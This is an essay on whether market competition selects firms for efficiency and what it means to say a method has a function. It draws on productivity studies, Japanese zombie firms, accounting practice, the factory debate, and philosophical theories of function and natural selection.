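Demand is harder to measure than output. A plant that sells a lot of concrete may be popular or may charge less, and a popular plant will charge more. Foster and colleagues therefore estimated how sales respond to price using only the price differences that go with differences in physical productivity. They assumed that a plant's popularity does not affect how much concrete it gets from its inputs. By their estimates, a concrete plant that charges 2 percent less than average should sell about 13 percent more. If it sells 50 percent more, they attribute the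 rest to demand.

The large gap between 5.0 and 1.2 largely reflects the fact that plants differ far more in demand than in productivity. One standard deviation of demand means selling about 3.2 times as much at the same price, while one standard deviation of physical productivity means getting perhaps a quarter more from the same inputs. If the estimates held for bigger changes, doubling either one would lower the risk of exit by roughly 3 or 4 percentage points. Productivity therefore matters to a plant's survival, but hardly any plant is twice as productive as the average, while many sell several times as much.

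Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) published the study in the *American Economic Review* under the same title. They kept the main conclusions that physically productive plants charge less and that earlier work understated both the productivity of new plants and the effects of efficiency and demand on survival.

In their theoretical model, a plant stays open if its advantage in demand, minus its cost per unit, is above a cut-off, so neither quality is enough by itself. If buyers will pay 5 cents more for one plant's bread than for another's, the first plant can spend 5 cents more on each loaf and be just as far above the cut-off. The cut-off is higher when buyers switch easily between sellers, and lower when it costs a lot to enter the industry. The same inefficient plant could therefore fail in one market and survive in another.

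### What "demand" may contain

In this study, demand is whatever makes a plant sell more than its price would predict. Foster and colleagues suggest it may reflect location, remaining differences in quality, or market power, and these have very different implications for whether competition rewards efficiency.

Location probably matters a lot for some of the products. More than 60 percent of the concrete, bread, ice and boxes, by weight, travelled less than 100 miles. A concrete plant beside a growing suburb can do well with mediocre equipment, while a better plant in a shrinking town can fail. Other firms can't copy the first plant's location, so its survival does little to spread its methods, as with the bakery that outlasts another because its town has lower rents.

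Market power could have a similar effect. If a plant's nearest rival is 80 miles away, builders have little choice, so the plant can survive despite high costs by charging a high price.

Higher quality would be a reason to think better of the survivors. If one bakery's bread tastes better, counting loaves misses something that buyers value, and part of what Foster and colleagues call demand is efficiency in a broader sense. They chose uniform products to limit this problem, and they argue that differences in quality would not obviously make productive plants charge less. This argument is weaker than it looks, because bread that takes more labour to make well would sell at a high price and show low physical productivity, which is the pattern they found.

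The measure also largely tracks plant size, because sales differ much more between plants than prices do. Foster and colleagues deliberately did not control for size and age, because they saw both as results of a plant's underlying strengths. That is reasonable, but some of the effect of demand may then come from past efficiency. A bakery that was unusually efficient twenty years ago may have used the savings to win customers who still buy from it out of habit. It would now appear in the data as a bakery with ordinary efficiency and strong demand.

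### How strongly markets select

Plants making the same product differ widely in productivity, which they would not do for long if competition quickly removed inefficient methods. The standard deviation of physical productivity among plants with the same product in the same year was over 20 percent. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a plant at the 90th percentile produces at least two-thirds more from the same inputs than one at the 10th. Among plants that stayed open, roughly 75 to 80 percent of a productivity gap remained after one year, and between a quarter and a third remained after five.

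This persistence shows that competition leaves large differences in place for years, but selection also needs that stability to spread a method. Demand was even more persistent, which gives the owner of a popular plant more reason to keep it open through a bad year.

A rough calculation shows that closures alone can raise average productivity only slightly. Suppose half the plants are one standard deviation above average in physical productivity, half are one below, and they are otherwise alike. Given the 1.2-point effect, about 18.4 percent of the more productive plants and 20.8 percent of the less productive ones close within five years. The more productive plants then make up 50.7 percent of the survivors instead of 50, which raises average productivity by about a third of one percent.

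Actual productivity in these industries rose by 5.1 percent over an average five-year period. Foster and colleagues attributed between 3.4 and 4.0 percentage points of this growth to improvements inside plants that stayed open. New plants replacing old ones contributed about 1.35 points, or roughly a quarter. If productivity had been measured by revenue, this contribution would have appeared to be only 0.9 points, because new plants charge less.

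In Alchian's terms, most of the growth came from adaptation rather than adoption. But the figures cannot show why the surviving plants improved. The workshop in Marx's example, whose owner copies a rival's method to avoid closing, would count as a surviving plant that improved itself. Competition may therefore have caused far more than a quarter of the growth, much of it because plants improved to avoid being driven out of business.

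The models of reinvestment also predict that profitable firms should grow faster than unprofitable ones. Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues tested this on Italian and French manufacturers in *Corporate Performances and Market Selection* (2010). More productive firms were generally more profitable, but neither productivity nor profitability did much to explain which firms grew. This is serious evidence against the market selection hypothesis, since reinvestment was supposed to select efficient firms where bankruptcy could not. Perhaps many owners take their profits out, while others don't want a larger firm or can't find the customers for one. An efficient firm that stays small can still influence its industry, but only if other firms copy it.

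Recent work has found a problem in how economists estimate productivity. They usually see only the firms that are still open, and a firm with a lot of capital can often survive at a level of productivity that would close one with less capital. Among survivors, firms with more capital therefore tend to be less productive, so estimates can understate how much capital contributes to output and credit the difference to productivity. Utamaru (2026) corrects for this by using changes in demand that occur after a firm has committed to its workers and machines but before it decides whether to close. In Japanese manufacturing, the correction lowers estimated productivity by up to 0.7 on a logarithmic scale, or about half. Foster and colleagues weighted inputs by their shares of cost, so this error does not affect their figures. But many other estimates of surviving firms' productivity could be far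 too high.

### Firms that lenders keep alive

In Japan in the 1990s, outside money commonly kept failing firms going, which Friedman had treated as an exception. Klein's *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007) describes a study by Kiyohiko Nishimura, Takanobu Nakajima and Kozo Kiyota of Japanese firms between 1994 and 1998. They found that relatively productive firms closed during the banking crisis of 1996 and 1997 while less productive ones survived. This happened mainly among new firms, and it contributed substantially to a fall in economy-wide productivity. Nishimura and colleagues concluded that natural selection had malfunctioned.

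Tae Okada and Charles Horioka replied that selection had continued but had changed direction. In their reading of the same episode, the most and the least efficient firms did well and those in between did badly, a pattern biologists call disruptive selection. They attributed it to unusual banking practices. Their description seems better than "malfunction", which assumes that selection is supposed to favour productivity. The banks were part of the selection environment, and many firms had come to depend for their survival on a lender who was willing to wait.

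Banks can have good reasons to wait, since a bank that lets a large borrower fail must admit its own loss. In 2008 Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap studied Japanese firms that would have been insolvent without their banks' help, which they called zombies. Industries with many zombies had lower productivity, and the healthy firms in them invested less and hired fewer people. By staying open, the zombies held on to workers and customers that better firms could have had. Efficient firms in these industries face rivals that can sell below cost for as long as their banks allow it.

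But firms can exit without failing. A reader commenting on Klein's post pointed out that owners are more likely to withdraw resources that have better uses elsewhere. A baker may close a profitable shop because a restaurant will pay more for the building, while a baker on a street with no such demand stays open. Klein agreed, and called this the basic problem with using a firm's survival to measure its performance. Some of the productive Japanese firms that disappeared may have left for similar reasons, although that would not explain why the pattern appeared during a banking crisis.

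High earnings can also protect a firm without help from a bank. *Distortions in firm selection* (2022) studied French, Italian and Spanish manufacturers during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. Other things being equal, firms with what the paper calls competitive rents, meaning earnings beyond what they needed to stay in business, were less likely to close, and this protection mattered more in the countries hit hardest. A relatively inefficient firm with a comfortable margin could therefore outlast a more efficient one that had been just breaking even, although some economists expect a recession to clear out inefficient firms.

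## Who decides what competition rewards?

The Japanese banks that kept failing firms open in the 1990s changed what a firm needed to survive. Probably nobody wanted Japanese industry to become less productive, but the outcome depended on choices by the bankers and by the officials who let them postpone the failures.

Competition removes methods that fail a test, but critics of the argument from selection think people normally set much of that test through laws, taxes, loans and purchases. On this view, selection favors methods that serve ends already present in its environment, so it cannot replace the choice of ends.

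### What makes up the selection environment

Nelson and Winter compared a firm's routines to genes and described a selection environment that favours some routines over others. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), points out that this environment includes institutions besides the market, and that firms help to make it. One bakery has to accept the price of flour, but all bakeries together affect that price, and a large chain may be able to get a law changed.

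Property law affects which costs a firm has to pay. Suppose a foundry's smoky furnace costs 100 a batch and does 30 of damage to the neighbours' washing, while a clean furnace costs 115. If the law lets the foundry smoke, the smoky furnace is cheaper. If the foundry must pay for the damage, the smoky furnace costs 130 and the clean one is cheaper. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that bargaining could lead to the clean furnace under either law. A single laundry that suffered all the damage could pay the foundry 20 a batch to switch, and both would gain. But hundreds of households would struggle to organise such a payment, so in a town the law may well decide which furnace the foundry uses.

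Property law can also affect wages. Marx's stone-breaking machine was profitable in America because labour cost more there than in England. *Introductory essay* (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999) gives H. J. Habakkuk's explanation that Americans could farm land on the frontier, where settlers largely disregarded Indigenous ownership. Workers with that alternative would not accept low wages, so employers had more reason to look for labour-saving machines. Historians dispute how much this mattered. If Habakkuk was right, decisions about who owned the land helped determine which machines were profitable.

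Bankruptcy law determines who bears a loss. Suppose an owner puts 20 of her own money into a business, borrows 80 and must repay 84. A safe method will bring in 110. A risky one is equally likely to bring in 160 or 40, an average of 100.

| Method | Owner's average gain if she must repay everything | Owner's average gain if she can walk away |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | 6 |
| Risky | −4 | 18 |

If she can walk away from the debt, the less productive method pays her better, because the lender bears part of the loss. A lender who expected this would charge more or refuse the loan. Lenders also determine how long a method has to become profitable. The bakery that faced two years of losses while it changed ovens would need a bank willing to wait if it had no reserves.

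Taxes can change the ranking of methods even when nobody intends it. In the earlier comparison of two methods, a tax of 10 on each unit of fuel would make the labour-intensive method cheaper. It would have this effect whether the government wanted to reduce smoke or just needed the money.

Public buyers often want things that other buyers would not pay for. Early transistors and other solid-state devices were worse than valves by most commercial standards, but the American military supported them because it wanted smaller equipment. MacKenzie and Wajcman argue that this support was particularly important in the early years. Since technologies often improve as people use them, a public buyer can affect which method private buyers prefer decades later.

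Private buyers' wants also matter greatly, since demand explained which American plants survived better than productivity did. But John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that firms create many of the wants they satisfy, partly through advertising. If so, those wants are not an independent standard for judging firms. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn almost all their wants from others, including the desire for novels and music, and that no single producer controls what they learn. Hayek is right that a learned want can be worth satisfying. Still, a firm that advertises well can outlast one that makes a better product, so competition partly shapes the wants by which firms are supposed to be judged.

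Even when success is measured by profit, what gets rewarded depends on who sets prices. In 1965 Soviet reformers tied managers' rewards more closely to profit, but officials still set prices and did not cut them when costs fell. A plant therefore earned most by continuing to make old products, whose costs had dropped far below their prices. MacKenzie and Wajcman report that innovation slowed as a result.

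These cases support the critics' claim that people's ends enter the test, but they don't show that anyone chose the test as a whole. A finance minister sets a fuel tax, a judge decides a case about smoke, and millions of people buy bread. Together they may eliminate a method that none of them had thought about.

### Profit depends on how firms calculate it

MacKenzie goes further and argues that firms can know their profits only through accounting practices, which differ between firms and change over time. He calls for "ethnoaccountancy", the study of how people do their financial reckoning, whether or not an accountant would approve.

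Suppose a bakery makes bread by hand on one line and by machine on another. Each line takes in 1,000 a week and spends 200 on materials. The hand line spends 500 on wages and 100 on equipment, while the machine line spends 100 on wages and 500 on equipment. The bakery also pays 300 for rent and an office, and it has to decide how to divide this shared cost between the lines.

| How the bakery divides the 300 | Profit of hand line | Profit of machine line | Total profit |
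|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to wages | −50 | 150 | 100 |
| In proportion to equipment costs | 150 | −50 | 100 |
| Equally | 50 | 50 | 100 |

An owner who allocates rent and office costs in proportion to wages may close the hand line because it seems to lose money. If those costs stay the same after the closure, her total profit of 100 becomes a loss of 100. MacKenzie describes a real case from the historian Judith McGaw's work on American papermaking in the early nineteenth century. The mills' accounts drew attention to the cost of labour and hid much of the cost of capital, which made it easier to justify replacing manual work with machines.

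Depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete, raises a similar problem. Suppose a computer server costs 1,200 and brings in 300 a year after running costs. A company that spreads the purchase over six years charges 200 a year and reports a profit of 100, while one that spreads it over three years charges 400 and reports a loss of 100. Both have the same cash so far, but they disagree about whether the server will still be useful in its fourth year.

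Large technology companies now face this problem with AI hardware. In January 2025 Meta raised its estimate of the useful life of certain servers from between four and five years to five and a half. The change was likely to add billions of dollars to that year's profit, according to The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025). In the same month Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI (*Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, 2025). One analyst estimated that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years (Fortune, 2026). According to the National Law Review, the chipmaker Nvidia replied to similar criticism that its customers base their estimates of four to six years on how long they have actually used the equipment.

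Accounts cannot protect a wasteful method forever, because a firm that runs out of cash cannot pay its bills with reported profits. But managers must choose a method before they know how much cash it will bring in. Lenders and shareholders also act on reported profits, so how a firm calculates profit can affect whether it gets the money to continue. And if every firm in a trade uses accounts that make a method look bad, it might never be tried.

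MacKenzie also reports what he calls fragmentary evidence that British and American firms relied heavily on short-term measures such as a division's profit, while Japanese firms used their internal accounts more as a way to get employees to follow a long-term manufacturing plan. A new machine that looked like a good investment to a Japanese firm might therefore have looked like a bad one to a British or American firm.

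### Did the factory win on cost or on control?

Before factories, much of English manufacturing used "putting out", in which merchants delivered materials to people's homes and paid them by the piece. These workers largely set their own hours, whereas factory owners set the hours and supervised the work. In *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974), the economist Stephen Marglin argued that owners adopted the factory because it gave them control and let them get more work out of people. In his view, it did not produce more output from the same inputs.

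Suppose a weaver at home works 8 hours a day, makes 8 yards of cloth and earns 8. In a factory she works 12 hours, makes 12 yards and earns 9. She still makes one yard an hour, so her labour is no more productive. But the labour cost of a yard has fallen from 1 to 0.75, and merchants who continue to employ weavers at home may lose their customers.

The historian David Landes replied in *What Do Bosses Really Do?* (1986) that the factory won because it produced goods more cheaply. *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Berg, 1988) notes that Landes emphasised machinery and the division of labour. Dividing a job into simple tasks lets people practise each one and may suggest ways to mechanise it. It also lets an employer pay for skill only where the work needs it, a point Charles Babbage made in the 1830s.

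Berg quotes an example from the 1760s that complicates Landes's reply. In Birmingham, a man stamped metal buttons while a child placed and removed each one, and together they made at least twice as many as the man could alone. The man earned 14 to 18 pence a day and the child one or two. At the midpoints of these wages, the pair cost 17.5 pence a day, while a man working alone would have taken two days and cost 32 pence to make as many buttons. But if the pair made exactly twice as many as the man alone, output per person did not rise, and the whole saving came from the child's low wage. Berg adds that children were often quick with their fingers, an advantage employers did not pay for. One overseer complained that girls who started at nine were "not so nimble as if they came at 7".

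Landes could be right that the factory was cheaper, and Marglin could also be right that it was no more technically efficient. They disagree about where the savings came from, so evidence that factories undercut home workers, which both of them expect, does not settle the dispute.

Marglin also has to answer the economist Paul Samuelson, who asked why workers didn't just borrow money and hire the equipment themselves if owners added nothing. Berg's account of credit suggests part of an answer. Many home workers owed money to the merchant who supplied them, so they could not easily buy materials or sell their work elsewhere. Their bargaining power also depended on the supply of labour. Workers in the early Lancashire cotton trade were relatively scarce and kept some control over their terms, while merchants in the East Midlands knitting trade, where too many people wanted work, could drive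 a much harder bargain.

The best evidence would be records of hours, pay and output for people doing the same work with the same tools at home and in factories. If output per hour was the same and only hours and pay differed, Marglin would be right about that trade. If factories produced more per hour, the next question would be why. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that factories saved on transport and stocks of materials and made it easier to check quality. These savings are real and could have occurred without new machines.

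But suppose the weaver makes 1.2 yards an hour only because an overseer keeps her from resting. Her output per hour has risen, but her output per unit of effort may not have. Whether the factory is more efficient then depends on whether her effort counts as an input. No one can answer that by keeping better records, because it is a question about what people ought to count.

The answer probably differs between trades. The historian Stanley Chapman estimates that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took about 2,000 hours of work on the spinning mules of 1780 and about 300 on the power-assisted mules of the mid-1790s. Stricter supervision could not plausibly account for a gain that large. Marglin's explanation is more convincing for workshops where owners brought hand workers together without powered machinery. Even powered machinery did not always require a factory. In Coventry, some silk weavers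 worked in "cottage factories", rows of houses whose looms ran off a shared steam engine.

Owners sometimes did pay extra for control. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II brought moulding machines into his Chicago factory to break a union. MacKenzie reports that the machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and that McCormick abandoned them after three years, when the union was gone. British mill owners likewise hoped the self-acting mule would discipline their spinners, but in Lancashire the men who ran the mules built a strong union and kept much of their control. Owners' reasons for adopting a machine are therefore weak evidence of what it did for them.

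### Hayek's market without a common end

Marglin's critics and defenders both ask what the factory was for. Hayek thought it was a mistake to ask what a market is for. In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), he distinguished an economy in the strict sense, such as a household or a single firm, from the network of exchange that connects such economies. A household can rank its ends and divide its resources accordingly. The network has no such ranking, so Hayek gave it a separate name, "catallaxy", from a Greek word for exchanging.

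Suppose a baker wants to pay for her daughter's piano lessons, the miller is saving for a boat, and the piano teacher gives money to a church. They help one another without agreeing on what ends to pursue, and the miller might even disapprove of the church. All of them need money, but none has to value it for its own sake. Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that, strictly speaking, there are no economic motives, only economic conditions that affect how people pursue their other ends.

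On this view the market has no purpose, so profit cannot be its purpose, and nobody can judge a market efficient or wasteful by how well it serves a common scale of needs. Knight had written that competition pushes resources into their "most important use", but Hayek denied that there is any single scale for ranking uses by importance.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks competition turns profit into everyone's purpose. It is a weaker reply to the criticism that people build ends into the test. The baker's wish for piano lessons still counts only as far as she can pay, which is the drawback Heyne acknowledged in valuing things by money. Hayek accepted this, and also that luck affects who becomes rich, but he defended the system by arguing that it improves the chances of anyone picked at random.

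Hayek also wanted the law to consist of general rules that do not aim at particular results. But a rule about smoke favours one furnace or the other, even if the judge knows nothing about either. Hayek recognised in 1944 that ordinary property rules deal poorly with smoke and noise, because owners do not bear all the effects. A legislature can avoid choosing between bakers and piano teachers, but any property law it writes will change some methods' chances of success.

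### Are the rules selected too?

A defender of the argument from selection can reply that governments compete too. If a state with bad rules loses wars or wealth, competition selects the rules, and nobody has to choose them either. Hayek held a version of this view. He thought that groups whose customs helped them grow had displaced other groups, often without anyone understanding why the customs worked.

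MacKenzie and Wajcman describe how world markets force countries to respond to technical changes abroad, and how the threat of war does the same, because a country that falls behind risks defeat. The German chemical company IG Farben moved from making synthetic ammonia to making wood alcohol and then petrol from coal, partly because the German state wanted supplies that a war could not cut off. In America, Du Pont also moved from ammonia to wood alcohol but did not go on to petrol.

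Competition between governments can also make them all worse off. Suppose two towns want the same factory. It is worth 10 to the town that gets it, but smoke from a dirty furnace would reduce that to 7. If both towns require a clean furnace, each has an even chance of getting the factory, for an average gain of 5. If only one drops the requirement, it gets the factory for certain and gains 7. But if both drop it, they average only 3.5. They would do better if a national government imposed the requirement on both, which is roughly what the Staffordshire potters had asked Parliament to do for their trade.

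When states compete for companies, what the competition rewards depends on who chooses the state. American companies can choose which state's corporate law applies to them, and many large ones choose Delaware. In 1974 the lawyer William Cary argued that states were competing to attract managers by weakening shareholder protections. Ralph Winter, another lawyer, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so managers would have reason to choose laws that protect investors. Employees and people who live near a company's factories have no direct say in which state it chooses, so even if Winter is right, states have little reason to compete for their approval.

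Selection among states is also much weaker than selection among firms. There are only about 200 states, their rules change often, and since 1945 very few have disappeared through conquest. The Soviet Union lasted about seven decades despite an economic system that discouraged innovation. Because so many different states can survive, competition leaves them a lot of freedom in choosing their rules.

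Britain's Parliament used some of that freedom in 1864, when it extended factory regulation to the potteries, and the industry survived. Earlier limits on the working day may also have helped change the machinery in cotton mills. MacKenzie cites G. N. von Tunzelmann's finding that owners ran steam engines faster and at higher pressure partly because they needed to get more work out of each hour.

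### How much room does slack leave?

Firms have some freedom too. A firm with few rivals can earn more than it needs to survive and spend the difference, which economists call slack, on something its owners or managers care about.

The historian David Noble thought American machine-tool makers had used automation to gain control over workers. One way to automate a machine tool was to record a skilled machinist's movements and play them back. Another was numerical control, in which the machine followed instructions that management could prepare in an office. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control because it took power away from machinists, and he concluded that capitalism's real goal was domination, with profit only a means to it.

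MacKenzie replies that a firm that pursued control at the expense of profit would shrink or die unless something protected it. Military funding had protected the American firms, which later lost much of their business to Japanese firms that cared less about controlling their workers. MacKenzie thinks the managers were following a rule of thumb when nobody could calculate which technology would pay best. One engineer in a 1968 study said that if labour was slightly cheaper, "I would mechanize anyway".

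Slack leaves room for chosen ends, but whoever controls the firm chooses them. Slack can also disappear when the firm is sold. Suppose an owner earns 40 a year more than she needs and spends 30 of it on a cleaner furnace than the law requires. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the remaining 10 a year is worth 200, while the full 40 would be worth 800 to a buyer who planned to go back to the dirty furnace. That buyer could offer her up to 600 more than the firm's remaining profits are worth to her, and even if she refused, her heirs might accept.

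Some owners have used property law to protect their ends from such offers. The physicist Ernst Abbe transferred the German optics company Carl Zeiss to a foundation whose rules protected the company's workers, and the company adopted an eight-hour day in 1900. Zeiss still has to earn enough to survive, but no heir can sell the foundation's shares and keep the money.

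## Does selection give methods an end, or only a condition of survival?

Zeiss had to make money to keep its eight-hour day, but few people would say that the eight-hour day was for making money. A defender of the argument from selection could reply that Abbe's wishes don't matter. If every method that fails to make money eventually disappears, then the remaining methods are for making money, just as hearts are for pumping blood although nobody designed them.

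Whether this reply works depends on what "end" means. Suppose a bakery lets its dough rise overnight in a cold room. The explanation for the method's survival may be that it saves night wages, while most people would say its function is to make bread. The baker's aim may be better flavour or a full night's sleep. Whether she, or anyone else, has a good reason to use the method is a further question, and the answer may be different again. Competition clearly helps explain why a method survives, but the claim that profit is a de facto end requires more than that explanation.

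### What is a baking method for?

Larry Wright proposed an influential definition of function in a 1973 article. A thing has the function of doing Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of its being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping sound. The definition doesn't require a designer, so it can cover hearts as well as corkscrews.

Wright's definition covers too much, as Christopher Boorse showed in 1976. In his example, a scientist notices a leak in a hose of poisonous gas, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, and knocking him out is a result of the leak, so by Wright's definition the leak's function is to knock him out.

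Ruth Millikan avoided this problem in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) by requiring a history of copying. In the philosopher David Buller's standard version of such theories, a trait has the function of producing an effect if, at some point in its evolution, it was selected over its alternatives because it produced that effect. Nobody copied the leak from earlier successful leaks, so it has no function. The history also sets a standard that a particular thing can fail to meet. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, because the few that did so are the reason there are more sperm.

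The cold room could have a function in this sense if new branches copy it and it has displaced other methods because of what it does. The function may be one that nobody intended. If the first baker wanted better flavour but the method spread only because it saved night wages, its function is to save night wages, not to improve flavour.

A bakery's method can still be for making bread, rather than for making a profit, even though a bakery that makes excellent bread at a loss will close. The quality of the bread affects the bakery's survival only through profit, just as how well a heart pumps affects natural selection only through the number of offspring the animal leaves. Biologists still say that hearts are for pumping and kidneys for filtering. Every organ that selection has shaped helped to leave offspring, so naming that as the function would not distinguish one organ from another.

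Karen Neander described in 1995 how such functions fit together. In her example, a mutation changes an antelope's haemoglobin, so its blood takes up more oxygen, it can graze higher up the mountain, and it leaves more offspring. All of these effects were selected for, and each produces the next. For the bakery, the chain runs from risen dough to bread, to sales, to a profit that pays for a second branch. Neander argued that to tell whether a part is malfunctioning, we should look at the effect most specific to it. By that test, the bakery's way of making bread hasn't malfunctioned if the bakery closes because its rent doubles, just as the antelope's haemoglobin hasn't malfunctioned if the antelope drowns in a flood.

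So a defender can say that profit is one function of a baking method, but only a remote one that it shares with the delivery van and the shop sign. This method earns its profit by making bread, and making bread better answers the question of what the method is for.

The answer changes when a method is profitable but doesn't serve buyers. Many London bakers in the nineteenth century added alum to their dough, which made bread from poor flour look like bread from better flour. If the practice spread because buyers were deceived, then on Millikan's theory its function was to mislead them. That seems to explain correctly why the alum was there, but a function need not be something anybody ought to want.

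It also matters when the selection happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* distinguishes backward-looking theories, which base a trait's function only on its past contributions to selection, from forward-looking ones, which base it on what the trait is disposed to do. If buyers began to avoid white bread, alum would keep its old function on a backward-looking theory but lose it on a forward-looking one. Godfrey-Smith suggested in 1994 that only recent selection should count. This seems sensible for firms because their methods can outlast the conditions that spread them.

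### Selection of and selection for

All these theories depend on the word "because", and survivors have many features that did not help them survive. Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984), as quoted on the blog Hodges' Model (2017), uses a child's toy to explain the difference between these features and the ones that did help. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of discs. Each disc has smaller holes than the one above it, so a good shake leaves the smallest balls at the bottom.

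Suppose the smallest balls are also the only green ones. Only green balls then fall through the toy, but they do so because they are small. A small red ball would have fallen through too, and a large green one would not. Sober calls this selection of green balls but selection for small size. A trait is selected for only if having it causes survival or copying.

In the earlier comparison, method B saved labour but burned more fuel than method A. When fuel is cheap, the bakeries using A close and the air over the town gets smokier. Competition has selected smoky bakeries, but for their low costs. If someone fitted a free filter to every chimney, the same bakeries would survive.

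When luck alone decides who survives, as with Borel's coin-tossers, there is no selection for anything.

Researchers cannot directly observe which traits are selected for in real firms. The closest they can get is an estimate like that of Foster and colleagues, who controlled for price when relating physical productivity to survival. Their estimate is evidence of selection for productivity, but it may also reflect other causes of survival that are correlated with productivity.

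### Can selection tell two traits apart?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *Against Darwinism* that when two traits always occur together, nothing in nature determines which one selection favoured. For example, in a pond where every small black dot is a fly, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots catch the same meals and leave the same number of offspring.

When a person does the selecting, their intention settles which trait is being selected for. In Fodor's example, Granny breeds zinnias to sell on market day. The flowers that fetch the best prices may all have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price, because that is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no intentions, so Fodor thought only a law of nature about which traits win could settle the matter. He doubted that there are any such laws. Being green is useful to a creature on a green background,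 unless it also hides the creature from its mates. Being large helps in some places and being small helps in others. He concluded that the theory of natural selection cannot explain why organisms have the traits they have.

In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) replied that Fodor had left out causes. Fodor admitted that the way the sorting toy works determines which trait it sorts by, even though no one does the sorting and no general law of selection is involved. Sober asked why mechanisms in nature could not determine which trait is selected for in the same way.

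He also thought that there were laws of the kind Fodor wanted, provided they specified the environment. His example was Fisher's explanation of why most species have about as many males as females. Suppose a population of 20 males and 60 females produces 120 young. Each has one father and one mother, so the males average six young and the females two. A parent who had sons will therefore have three times as many grandchildren per child as a parent who had daughters. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise and mating is random, selection favours having sons until the numbers are equal.

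One law of this kind is that B is cheaper than A whenever four hours of labour cost more than three units of fuel. It holds at prices no baker has ever faced and does not depend on anyone's intentions. Fodor was right that neither method is better "in general", but it does not follow that there is no fact about which one wins at given prices, or why.

Other critics suggested experiments. Fodor had asked whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. In letters to the *London Review of Books*, printed under the heading *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (2007), Simon Blackburn pointed to animals such as ptarmigan, which change colour with the seasons and so benefit from camouflage all year but from being white only in snow. Tim Lewens proposed dyeing some polar bears green. If the green bears did just as well, whiteness was probably a by-product of selection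 for something else, such as warm fur. Lewens conceded that the dye could not separate being white from matching the snow, since green bears would lack both traits, but he thought this did not matter because a polar bear matches the snow by being white.

A similar test can separate satisfying customers from getting their money. In a prosperous town with honest bakers, the two always go together, so the bakers who survive do both. But a hungry person with no money doesn't help a bakery survive, and a customer who never notices the alum helps as much as one who gets good bread. Competition therefore selects for taking payment, and for satisfying people only where their satisfaction affects whether they pay.

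Fodor's comparison of being selected to getting rich does more damage to the idea of a de facto end than to Darwin's theory. Every rich person got rich somehow, by inheritance, cunning, luck or robbery, but there is no theory of getting rich as such. Sober agreed that different cases of selection may have little of substance in common, but replied that biology needs only models of the particular routes. Methods also become profitable by many different routes. If we know only that a method was profitable, we know that it passed the test, but not whether it did so by saving fuel, pleasing buyers or deceiving them.

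### Dennett's reasons without a reasoner

Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), argued that there can be purposes nobody has in mind. A caddis fly larva builds a sieve that catches food from running water. The sieve's design is strikingly similar to a lobster trap's, and the features of both exist for good reasons. The trap's makers mostly understood those reasons and could put them in a patent application. The reasons for the sieve's features are not represented anywhere, including in the larva's brain and in the process that shaped the sieve. Dennett called such unrepresented reasons "free-floating rationales".

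In another essay, which the blog New Savanna (2015) quotes, Dennett distinguished how a thing came about from what it is for. Natural selection, he wrote, "starts with how come and arrives at what for". The blog's author thinks Dennett's idea of the free-floating rationale is a poor solution to a deep problem.

The rationale seems real enough for the purposes of explanation, despite the worry that it adds nothing to the causal story, in which larvae with better sieves ate more and left more offspring. Knowing what the sieve is for helps a biologist predict how it would evolve if the current slowed or the food got smaller. Likewise, an economist who learns that a conventional markup covers bakers for bad weeks can predict that it will be higher where trade is less steady, even if every baker just copied it from the last one.

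Selection is also limited as a source of ends. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett described purpose in nature as real but reducible. He wrote that selection can only filter, so we can say at most that a suitable variant will spread if one turns up. In the baking example, nobody tried the method that would have cost 200, so it could not spread. Dennett thought human designers differ from selection only in degree, since some engineers also adopt whatever happens to occur to them.

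Fodor was not persuaded. In an exchange printed in Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Dennett on Adaptationism* (2007), he and Dennett argued about spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces left where arches support a dome. Dennett observed that by-products can exist only where something else was selected for. Fodor answered that an architect's plans show which parts of a building are by-products, and asked whether the distinction survives when there is no architect.

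Markets are an intermediate case. They have no architect, but they contain millions of people who choose with something in mind, such as a buyer who picks a loaf for its taste or a lender who refuses a loan. Their intentions settle what each of them is selecting for. No one needs to have in mind the combined result, which may be that small bakeries disappear.

Dennett also held that interpreting nature's purposes always leaves some freedom, according to Millikan in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*. In his example of a vending machine with a device that rejects some coins, whether a rejection was an error depends on the purposes of the people who use the machine. The economists who said that natural selection had "malfunctioned" in Japan in the 1990s likewise had to supply a purpose themselves, because records of which firms survived contain no standard of error.

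### Does "it exists because it is useful" explain anything?

Social scientists often explain a practice by its usefulness without describing any process of selection. G. A. Cohen defended such explanations in *Karl Marx's Theory of History: A Defence* (1978). He needed them because he read Marx as explaining a society's property relations by how they help its productive power grow.

Cohen's model case was an industry in which firms grow and large firms produce more cheaply. He thought we could have good evidence that the firms grew because growth would cut their costs, even without knowing how that fact led to their growth. Managers might have foreseen the savings, or firms might have grown for various reasons and competition removed those that had stayed small. Either account would complete the explanation, but Cohen thought the explanation could be given before either was established, just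 as people knew that striking matches lights them long before they knew the chemistry.

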